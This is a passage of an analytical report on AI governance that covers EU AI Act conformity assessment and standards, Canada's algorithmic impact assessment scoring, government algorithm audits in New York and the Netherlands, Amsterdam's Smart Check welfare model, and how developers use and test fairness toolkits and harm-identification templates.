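
Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the three parts of self-assessment. The developer verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. The procedure doesn't require the checkers to be different people from the builders, so it may fall short even of an internal audit.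 The outside assessment described on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page is more demanding. An independent organisation called a notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation, and continues to monitor the quality management system.

The 2026 amendments clarify that including an AI safety component in a regulated product doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to use an outside assessor. Manufacturers may still assess themselves if the product's own law allows it and they apply official standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements. Any high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification.

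Much therefore depends on the official standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, explains that the Commission reviews each standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Manufacturers who follow the standard are then legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The standards can settle practical questions that the Act leaves open, such as which statistical properties of a data set are worth measuring, an example given by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank. In November 2026, the Ombudsman announced a request for more openness about how the standards bodies do this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

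The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, reports that it became applicable as an official standard on 14 October 2026. The law firm CMS says the draft version translates Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. The standard for Article 9, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft in May. Until the Commission cites a standard for Article 9, a developer can gain a presumption of compliance for its quality management but not for its risk management. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not provide a presumption of compliance for either.

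### When the duties start

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Under the original Act, they would have applied from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, citing delays in preparing the standards and setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. The deployer's impact assessment is in the same part of the Act, so the hospital would not have to complete one until December 2027 either.

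If a developer has lawfully sold even one copy of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. That deadline applies to the hospital's screener if the hospital counts as a public authority, but a screener made only for supermarkets could stay exempt indefinitely.

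This gives a developer a reason not to change an old system. Redesigning the supermarket screener to stop it penalising career breaks might count as a significant change and trigger all the duties at once, while leaving the fault in place would not. Discrimination law applies either way, but enforcement depends on somebody noticing the problem and bringing a case.

### Evidence of effect

Adoption surveys measure how many organisations use a framework, which is only the first of the five steps from a tool to less harm. A "yes" is hard to interpret for NIST's framework because organisations can choose which categories to apply. One company that answers yes may have worked through all 72 subcategories, while another may have written a two-page AI policy. A count of ISO certificates is more exact because each certificate has a date and a scope, but it doesn't measure how many people the certified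 companies' systems harm.

The bodies that write the frameworks describe the benefits they expect from adoption. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* does so in a section on effectiveness. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything". It was published sixteen months before the first duties the standard supports take effect. Neither document reports a measured fall in incidents or change in how systems behave, so neither is evidence that adoption reduces harm. An outcome study would compare incident rates or system behaviour at organisations that adopted a framework and at similar ones that didn't.

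Researchers can't study how the AI Act's high-risk duties work in practice until the duties start. The Commission will eventually need such a study, because Article 43 obliges it to consider how well self-assessment has prevented or minimised risks before it uses its power to require outside assessment in the seven areas where developers now assess themselves. Researchers could compare screeners that first went on sale just before 2 December 2027, and so escape the duties, with those that first went on sale just after. But a developer can escape the duties by selling a single copy before that date, and the developers that hurry to do so may differ from the rest.

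ISO/IEC 42001 offers a better opportunity to test whether certification reduces harm, because developers obtain their certificates at different times. Researchers could take a few thousand job applications that experienced nurses have already judged, run them through a dozen developers' screening tools every six months, and see whether wrongful refusals fall faster at newly certified developers than at those still waiting for a certificate. This would be a small study of a proxy measure, and less convincing than existing comparisons of injury rates between inspected and uninspected workplaces. But it wouldn't depend on anyone reporting an incident, and if the tools performed no better after certification, it would be hard to argue that certification had helped applicants.

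## Impact assessments and audits of government algorithms

Canada introduced an impact assessment for its federal departments in 2019, but deployers in the EU won't have to complete one before December 2027. Auditors in the Netherlands and New York have checked how well officials control their algorithms, and Amsterdam tried nearly every available safeguard on one welfare system.

### Canada's questionnaire

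Canada's rules cover software that makes or supports an administrative decision, which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines as one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Departments building such software must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. The government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, instructs staff to fill it in at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish the second version. They must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the software's functions or scope change.

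The form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning whatever the department does to manage the risk.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
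| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw impact score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four levels the system is assigned.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | Not required | The software may |
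| II, moderate | 26–50% | Required | The software may |
| III, high | 51–75% | Required | A human must |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | Required | A human must |

The peer review duty comes from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, under which the department chooses its own reviewers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the rule on human decisions. At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, test and monitor the system's outcomes, and give people a way to challenge a decision.

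A department that wants software to decide applications for a disability benefit might score 98 of 169 risk points (58%), which puts the system at level III. If the department also scores 62 of 77 mitigation points (80.5%), a 15% deduction lowers the risk score to 83.3 points (49.3%), which is level II. With 61 mitigation points (79.2%), there is no deduction and the system stays at level III, where, unlike at level II, a human has to make the final decision on each application.

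The deduction lowers a system's level only when the raw score is near a boundary. A system with a raw score of 60% drops to 51%, which is still level III. There is a case for rewarding safeguards, since a department that has them probably poses less risk, but the deduction is the same 15% whether or not the safeguards suit the system. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still score 87% and earn the deduction.

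The instructions also require staff to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so knowing less about a system can lower its risk level. A department with 90 risk points (53%) would be at level III, but if it didn't know the answers to questions worth six of those points, it would have 84 (49.7%) and be at level II, even with no safeguards. The weights are also odd, because a system with the worst possible answer to all 20 impact questions and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which counts as moderate.

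Systems at the lowest impact level face few requirements. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes a completed assessment of software that categorises and triages claims data. The software scored 30 points on an older version of the form, which placed it at level I. Its requirements are listed as "None" for peer review, analysis of effects on different groups, and public notice.

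### Which systems get an assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish the final results of their impact assessments before a system goes into production, but few have appeared. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* put the total at 18 in 2024, and the World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, counted 22 by that August. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half came from the immigration department and that their quality was uneven. Departments are supposed to put the assessments on the government's open data portal, but only some are there, according to the law professor Scassa in *Canada's proposed AI Register*.

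In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of its AI systems, with 409 entries. Nobody can calculate how many of these systems have gone without a required assessment, because there is no list of the systems that need one. The 22 assessments equal about 5% of the entries, but most of the systems may not need an assessment. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all the entries and found that departments use 86% of the systems internally. The register also includes projects that departments are only exploring (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Counting only the 14% that are not internal, about 57 systems, could leave out tools that only civil servants see but that support decisions about members of the public.

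The register can't fully solve this problem because it is unlikely to include systems that departments never recorded. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* explains that officials compiled the register from existing records, including the published assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests.

New York City also lacks a complete list. On 27 August 2026 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a follow-up to a 2023 audit of how city agencies govern AI, which is separate from the Comptroller's audit of how the city enforces its hiring law. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation had only partly implemented each of the three 2023 recommendations by April 2026. It had not yet set requirements for approving AI tools, procedures for checking data quality, or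 rules for monitoring accuracy and bias, and agencies still disagreed about what counts as AI.

City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city has no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for complaints about them. The city relies on agencies to report their own tools, and the risk assessments are voluntary. A spokesperson replied that the city was reviewing the recommendations and that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. The record number could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or that they are using more AI. A law also required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June to evaluate agencies' tools and take complaints. City Hall said in the summer that it had budgeted for six posts, but it hadn't announced any further plans.

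The 2023 audit shows that officials can be unaware of AI in their own programmes. The Department of Buildings told the auditors that it had no AI policies because it didn't use AI. But according to The Forum, a local newspaper, the department allowed inspectors to use AI tools to look for defects in the façades of tall buildings, and didn't ask them to report it. An AI tool could miss loose masonry without anyone at the department knowing that the inspector had used one. State agencies may have similar gaps. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, reports that only 13 of about 100 state agencies disclosed any AI that could directly affect the public.

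These audits of governance are good evidence that officials don't know about all the systems they run. They provide much less evidence about harm, which requires examining the systems themselves, because the auditors were checking policies and lists. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* examined MyCity, a website for city services, and concluded that its chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information.

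### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and policy, audited individual algorithms. It first wrote a set of basic requirements, because the government had none. Its report *Understanding algorithms* (2021) groups them under governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, general IT controls such as access and back-ups, and ethics. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the court chose nine algorithms in use at the time, checked each against the requirements, and found that three met them all.

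| What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|
| Decides whether someone is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Matches traffic fines to number plates | Passed |
| Checks benefit payments | Passed |
| Forecasts where and when incidents are likely, for the police | Failed: no check for bias |
| Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Failed: the agency couldn't verify that it worked correctly |
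| Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed: no agreement with the supplier about who was responsible for what |
| Awards housing benefit | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Decides on Covid support for businesses | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Assesses state pension applications | Failed: weak IT controls |

The two-thirds failure rate can't be applied to all government algorithms, because the auditors picked systems with a large effect on people or a high risk of careless use. A failure also doesn't mean that anyone was hurt. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, which a dishonest employee could exploit, but the auditors didn't report that anyone had. The passport finding is closer to harm, because an algorithm that wrongly rejects photographs of people with darker skin would discriminate, and the agency couldn't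 check for this on its own.

The minister responsible for digital government promised immediate action in response to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The police and the migration service responded less readily, and the report calls their reaction "particularly worrying". The auditors could recommend changes but had to leave it to ministers to press the two organisations to make them.

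The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems and had listed only 5% in the public Algorithm Register. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was performing as expected. The auditors also warned that organisations have an incentive to classify systems as low risk, because high-risk systems will face extra duties under the AI Act. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reported a warning from the Dutch data protection authority that government agencies still widely used algorithms that discriminate.

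The 2024 survey covered a different and much larger set of systems, so it can't show whether the six failing organisations fixed their problems. But its results suggest that careful checking hadn't become routine across the government after the 2022 audit.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications for the city's investigators to examine, in 2019. Officials had good reason to be careful, because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* later obtained several versions of the model and the city's test results. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story, and Lighthouse Reports'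 *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the journalists' analysis.

An investigation is unpleasant even for applicants who have done nothing wrong, because officials can demand bank statements, summon them and visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a real problem in a larger share of cases. It forecast that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

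The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Its designers chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it produced its scores. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the investigators' prejudices.

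#### Assessments and consultation

The city completed several assessments before the pilot. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists a data protection impact assessment, a human rights impact assessment, an AI impact assessment and an ethics guide. EU law requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In it, the organisation explains what it will do with the data, whether it needs to, what could go wrong and how it will prevent that. A human rights or fundamental rights assessment also covers matters such as equal treatment, even where the data handling is lawful.

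The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. After the council's members first saw the plan in autumn 2021, the city reduced the number of variables and dropped age. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop, but the city continued. The council argued that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

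#### The bias and the reweighting

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged to see which flags were mistakes, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show why the choice of measure matters.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
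| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three rows make the model look biased against foreigners, and the last makes it look biased against the Dutch. If the true share of faulty applications differs between two groups, a model usually can't close all these gaps at once. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

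The city then tried reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. The team gave faulty applications more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not, and did the opposite with sound applications. For example, a faulty application from a non-Western applicant might count as 0.8 of a case and one from a Western applicant as 1.2. This makes the model less likely to treat facts that are common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

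In tests, the correction almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and internal testing suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team did not try to correct the gap between men and women, and the model's bias against full-time parents got worse. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

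#### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model over several months. This time a flag could lead to an investigation, although an enforcement officer first checked whether the case warranted one. The model was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more and was hardly any better at finding applications with real problems. It was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction.

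| Who did the flagging | Whom they wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, in tests | Men and non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Men, with little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people, so the cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants and produced too many flags. Lighthouse Reports considers this problem easy to fix and the new bias harder to explain.

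Some of the bias may have been due to chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 women wrongly flagged and 80 men. Chance alone typically shifts that gap of 18 by about 13. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city couldn't "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. Some of the team wanted about another 12 months to test and refine it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the project in late November 2023. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

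### Whether stopping it prevented harm

When the project ended, caseworkers resumed the screening, so the process was no fairer than it had been in 2019. The city's own analysis had found caseworkers biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the model wrongly flagged in the pilot.

It probably spared some people a needless investigation. At their usual rate of 7%, caseworkers would have flagged about 112 of the 1,600 applications. Suppose the model flagged 12%, or 192, and half of the flags from each led nowhere. Then 96 people would have faced a needless investigation with the model and 56 with the caseworkers, a difference of 40 over the pilot and more in each year the city kept using the model. The 12% is an assumption, but the model did flag more people and was hardly more accurate, so the direction of the difference isn't in doubt. By the same reasoning, the pilot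 may have harmed a few dozen people.

Amsterdam's caution looks much better when compared with launching its first model untested. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. It suspended the model after journalists found it biased against women, parents and people who weren't native Dutch speakers. Amsterdam's bias test prevented something similar before any applicant was affected.

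Stopping could have been a loss if another year of work would have improved the model. The Dutch auditors made a related point in 2022. After the Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm for assessing applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

Smart Check therefore counts as harm avoided, on a small scale that nobody measured, but not as a reduction in the harm that welfare applicants already suffered. The finding about the caseworkers had the most potential to reduce that harm, and the city came across it only because it needed something to compare the model with. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

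### Paperwork and its alternatives

Critics say that officials who assess their own systems will fill in the form just to complete it. Scoring rules that reward ignorance, and the Dutch incentive to call a system low risk, make this criticism more plausible. Das and colleagues warn that Canada's register could turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise", because its entries describe technical capabilities but leave out the training, discretion and uncertainty involved in using the systems. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a paper about the AI Act's fundamental rights assessments, argues that people need a way to challenge the results, and that authorities should check assessments before harm occurs and fund public participation.

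Amsterdam completed more assessments of Smart Check than most governments would have, but they didn't stop a model that failed on its first real applicants. This is evidence against relying on better forms to prevent such failures. The city's register entry lists the model as "Out of use" but still includes the claims that it treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff.

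Welfare recipients got age removed from the model, a bias test led to the reweighting, and a pilot with a stated aim led a politician to end the project. Outsiders ended other Dutch systems. Journalists exposed Rotterdam's model, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life (OpenGlobalRights, *Hollow rights victories?*). No completed questionnaire stopped any of these systems by itself.

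That comparison is a little unfair to questionnaires, because most of their benefit may be out of public view. If a Canadian department drops a project after the first round of questions, it has no final assessment to publish, so the public record contains only the projects that went ahead. Questionnaires can also prompt testing. Amsterdam might not have checked for bias or met the Participation Council if its procedures hadn't called for it. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) describe a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José. They consider the most important question to be how organisations respond to the evidence an assessment produces.

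Canada could show, with little extra work, whether departments change or abandon systems after assessing them. Departments already complete the assessment form twice. If they published both versions, along with the first version for any project they abandoned, researchers could count how many systems were changed or dropped. Researchers could also check whether mitigation scores cluster just above 62 points, which would suggest that staff adjust their answers to earn the deduction from their risk score. With only a few dozen assessments, a cluster would have to be large to be strong evidence of this. Scoring "don't know" as the riskiest answer would also give departments a reason to find out.

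None of this would measure harm directly. As with the hospital's screener, that would require re-examining a random sample of decisions to refuse or investigate, whether a model or a caseworker made them.

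## Toolkits, checklists and templates used by developers

Developers have tools of their own for finding problems while they build a model. Most are voluntary, and many are free.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness toolkit | The model's decisions, the correct answers, and the group each person belongs to | Error and selection rates for each group, and sometimes a corrected model |
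| Model card | Test results and whatever else the developer knows about the model | A short document on what the model is for and where it works badly |
| Harm-identification template | A description of the system and the people it affects | A list of possible harms, often with ideas for preventing them |
| Checklist | The team's answers at each stage of a project | A record of which precautions the team took |

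The best-known fairness toolkits are Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft; AI Fairness 360, from IBM; and Aequitas, from the University of Chicago. All three compare a model's results across groups. Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 also include methods for reducing the gaps between groups, while Aequitas is best known for its bias reports. Auditors use some of the same software.

In a model card for the screener, the developer might explain that it built the tool to sort applications for nursing posts, tested it with a cut-off of 50, and found that it wrongly refuses 30% of suitable applicants with career breaks. A hospital that read this could have recruiters check every application that shows a career break. But a card contains only what the developer tested and chose to disclose, and it doesn't help if the hospital's purchasing department files it without reading it.

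Templates prompt developers to think about harm before they have any test results. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of Microsoft's template for responsible AI (RAI). One of the template's goals covers systems that affect access to necessities such as jobs, loans and housing. The developer names the people affected, chooses which demographic groups to prioritise, and explains how the system might affect each group. A developer who thinks the goal doesn't apply writes "N/A" instead.

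### One toolkit run

Suppose the screener's engineers go back to their 2,000 test applications and add a column for career breaks of more than a year. They give the toolkit that column, the recruiters' past decisions and the model's decisions. The toolkit splits the applications into those with such a break and those without, and calculates the same rates for each group.

| Measure | Career break (400 people) | No break (1,600 people) |
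|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 7.5% |
| All applicants scoring above the cut-off | 20% | 45% |
| Suitable applicants refused | 30% | 7% |
| Unsuitable applicants let through | 3% | 8% |

The error rates look similar because the recruiters had rejected three-quarters of the applicants with breaks, and the model usually agrees with those rejections. The third row shows the harm. The toolkit calculates each of the four rates just as easily as the others, so the engineers have to know which one matters for a nurse.

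They then look for the cause in the 10,000 older applications that they used to train the model. Recruiters had accepted 500 of the 2,000 applicants with breaks (25%) and 3,500 of the 8,000 others (44%), so the model learned to treat a break as a bad sign. AI Fairness 360 includes a correction called reweighing, similar to the one Amsterdam tried on Smart Check. It gives each old application a weight:

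weight = number expected if group and decision were unrelated ÷ actual number

Recruiters accepted 40% of all applicants. If breaks had made no difference, they would have accepted 800 of the 2,000 people with breaks. They accepted 500, so each of those 500 applications now counts as 800 ÷ 500 = 1.6.

| Group and past decision | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break, accepted | 500 | 800 | 1.60 |
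| Break, rejected | 1,500 | 1,200 | 0.80 |
| No break, accepted | 3,500 | 3,200 | 0.91 |
| No break, rejected | 4,500 | 4,800 | 1.07 |

With these weights, both groups have an acceptance rate of 40%. The engineers retrain the model and run the toolkit again. Suppose the model now refuses 14 of the 100 suitable applicants with breaks, down from 30, and 56 of the 700 others, up from 50. The gap in wrongful refusal rates has shrunk from 23 percentage points to 6. The overall error rate has risen from 8% to 8.4% because the model accepts more people whom the recruiters had rejected.

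Some of those extra "errors" may be improvements, but the toolkit cannot identify them because it uses the recruiters' decisions as the correct answers. Suppose that 60 of the 300 test applicants with breaks whom the recruiters rejected were good nurses, and that the original model refused 58 of those 60. It would then have refused 88 of 160 suitable people, or 55%, while the toolkit reported 30%.

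The toolkit also can't compare groups that nobody recorded. The engineers found this gap because they thought to add a column for career breaks. They may have no data on disability, and the hospital might have some but, as a separate organisation, may not be free to share it. Small groups are hard to assess even with good data. If only eight of the 100 suitable applicants with breaks are men, a single refusal changes the men's rate by 12.5 percentage points.

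Finally, like any model evaluation, the run covers only past applications at one cut-off. Amsterdam's reweighted model did well in a similar test but then showed the opposite bias on live applications, so a better toolkit result is still a proxy measure.

### How developers use the tools

Developers appear to use these tools more than they did a few years ago. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. In studies from before 2022, participants generally knew little about fairness toolkits. Since 2023, researchers have found practitioners using toolkits to audit products, filling in model cards, and adapting checklists to their own projects.

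The evidence for this increase is indirect, because most of the studies interviewed different people at different companies. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI may also be more likely than their colleagues to have tried a toolkit. Vaast did interview the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought that people in the field had come to take AI ethics more seriously, but their impression of attitudes doesn't show what anyone did to a product.

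Developers can also use a toolkit badly. More than 120 of the studies found that practitioners lacked the necessary expertise or training. In an earlier study by Deng, participants tried to remove bias by deleting sensitive columns such as sex. For the screener, deleting the career-break column would achieve little, because the model could still infer the gap from the dates of each job. Balayn found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. The screener's engineers could do this by reporting only the error rates of 10% and 7.5%.

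Lack of time makes both problems worse. More than 120 studies also reported that companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners said bias checks stayed superficial because the launch schedule left no time for more thorough ones, and some worried that their documentation was becoming a box-ticking exercise. At some companies, however, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets, which gives people a reason to keep it up.

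In 2023, Nahar and colleagues observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation. Its governance team had written templates and training materials, and coached the data scientists in using them. One data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation and filled in only the part that helped with her immediate task. Another team completed its templates after the work, to show clients that it had complied, and would still have been included in a count of completed forms. This was only one organisation, but its governance team was unusually helpful, so poor instructions are unlikely to explain this behaviour.

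### Whether anyone has tested them

Researchers looking for tests of these tools have found few that measure more than ease of use. Of the 37 publications that Berman and colleagues examined, four (11%) directly discussed whether a tool was effective. Two of those four (5% of the 37) studied "initial effectiveness". Both concerned workshop guides, one tried out in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. Berman and colleagues chose their sample for variety from a list of 145 tools, so these percentages don't apply to the whole field.

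Their review also explains why a good usability result can mislead. Evaluators often gave one person a tool and a public dataset, such as American census records from 1994, whereas developers usually work in teams. A tool can also be so easy to use that people trust it too much. Some usability results were also poor. In one evaluation, almost half of the participants couldn't correctly interpret what a model had done when they relied on the tool alone.

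Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, covered far more tools but used a less demanding test. For 36.3% of 226 tools (about 82), they found some sign that the creators had checked the tool's usability or effectiveness, and even a hypothetical case study counted. The share whose creators showed that the tool changed a product must therefore be smaller, possibly much smaller.

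They also found that most tools were for designers and developers, particularly for preparing data and building models. Few were for the organisations that deploy AI or the people it affects. The hospital manager who sets the screener's cut-off has far fewer tools to choose from than its engineers do.

Deng and colleagues' review suggests that this lack of testing continued into 2025. Interviews were the main method in the 161 studies, and only two studies included a controlled experiment. The review covered only research in which practitioners took part, so it would have left out any study that measured outcomes by comparing finished products without involving their developers. Still, two experiments is very few for a practice that large companies have adopted, especially when surgical checklists have been tested in studies that counted deaths.

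Boege and two co-authors expected to submit a review of responsible-AI practices by the end of 2024, but their plan for it contains no results. Another review, *Challenges of responsible AI in practice*, concludes that responsible-AI guidelines "currently fail to impact practice", partly because the guidelines are abstract, success is hard to measure, and companies lack people who push for the work or are accountable for it. That conclusion is about written guidelines and may be too harsh for a toolkit that gives an engineer a specific number to improve.

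### Questionable measures in official tools

Some tools include measures that don't suit the purpose. *Risky Analysis*, a World Privacy Forum report by Kaye and Dixon (2023), examined governance tools that governments and international organisations had published or promoted. More than 38% of them mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that researchers had criticised. That would be seven tools out of 18, the total given in *The well intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Kaye and Dixon also found such measures in at least 12 items in the OECD's public catalogue of AI tools.

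A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute identifies the three measures as SHAP and LIME, which are methods for explaining a model's output, and software versions of the four-fifths rule. In American hiring, the four-fifths rule is one part of a more complicated legal test. Software that reduces it to a threshold of 0.8 can pass or fail a loan or welfare system in a country whose courts have never used the rule. The hospital's auditors made a similar choice when they borrowed the rule. Their figure of 0.70 is a good reason to investigate the screener, but it doesn't establish that the hospital broke the law.

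SHAP and LIME estimate how much each piece of information pushed a particular score up or down. For a nurse who scored 42, SHAP might attribute a loss of 12 points to her career break, which could help her contest the refusal. IAPP reports that Kaye and Dixon are concerned that people typically use these methods to explain a single decision. Explaining one nurse's score doesn't show how often the model refuses suitable nurses with career breaks.

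People can also read too much into the explanations, which can make a tool worse than having none. Deng and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Kaur found data scientists trusting charts from such tools without fully understanding them, and explaining away the model's suspicious behaviour.

The World Privacy Forum's figure counts tools that merely mention one of the measures, and Kaye and Dixon didn't link any of those tools to a person who was harmed, so the figure doesn't measure harm. But a government's recommendation influences developers who lack the training to judge a measure themselves, and Deng and colleagues' review suggests there are many such developers.

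### Experiments on spotting harms

Two recent studies tested ways to help people think of more harms when filling in an assessment. Both measured what people wrote down, which is closest to the second of the five steps, finding a problem.

#### Stories for unmotivated developers

After watching data scientists ignore the templates, Nahar and colleagues tried to make the harms more vivid. They built a system that uses a language model to write short stories about a developer's own product going wrong. It combines types of harm with people the developer might overlook, rewrites the results to be more surprising and concrete, and picks the most severe. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs gives low priority to a lift that only one disabled employee uses. The lift breaks down and traps him for hours.

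The experiment had 29 participants, who each worked on one of their own AI projects. The recruitment advertisements described a study of model evaluation in general, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about responsible AI. Each participant first completed one part of Microsoft's template without any stories. For a second part, they were randomly assigned to see either these vivid stories or plainer ones of about the same length, which a language model had written from a simple prompt.

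| Average per participant | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Subtracting the change in the plain-story group from the change in the vivid-story group gives an effect of about 10 minutes and 1.15 harms. The effect on time is large, but time is a weak measure because people also take longer when they are confused or ask for more stories. One participant spent 31 minutes reading five stories. The increase in categories of harm is more useful because it means participants weren't just repeating one idea in different words. One participant who had thought stereotyping didn't apply to his system changed his mind after a story reminded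 him of his wife's country.

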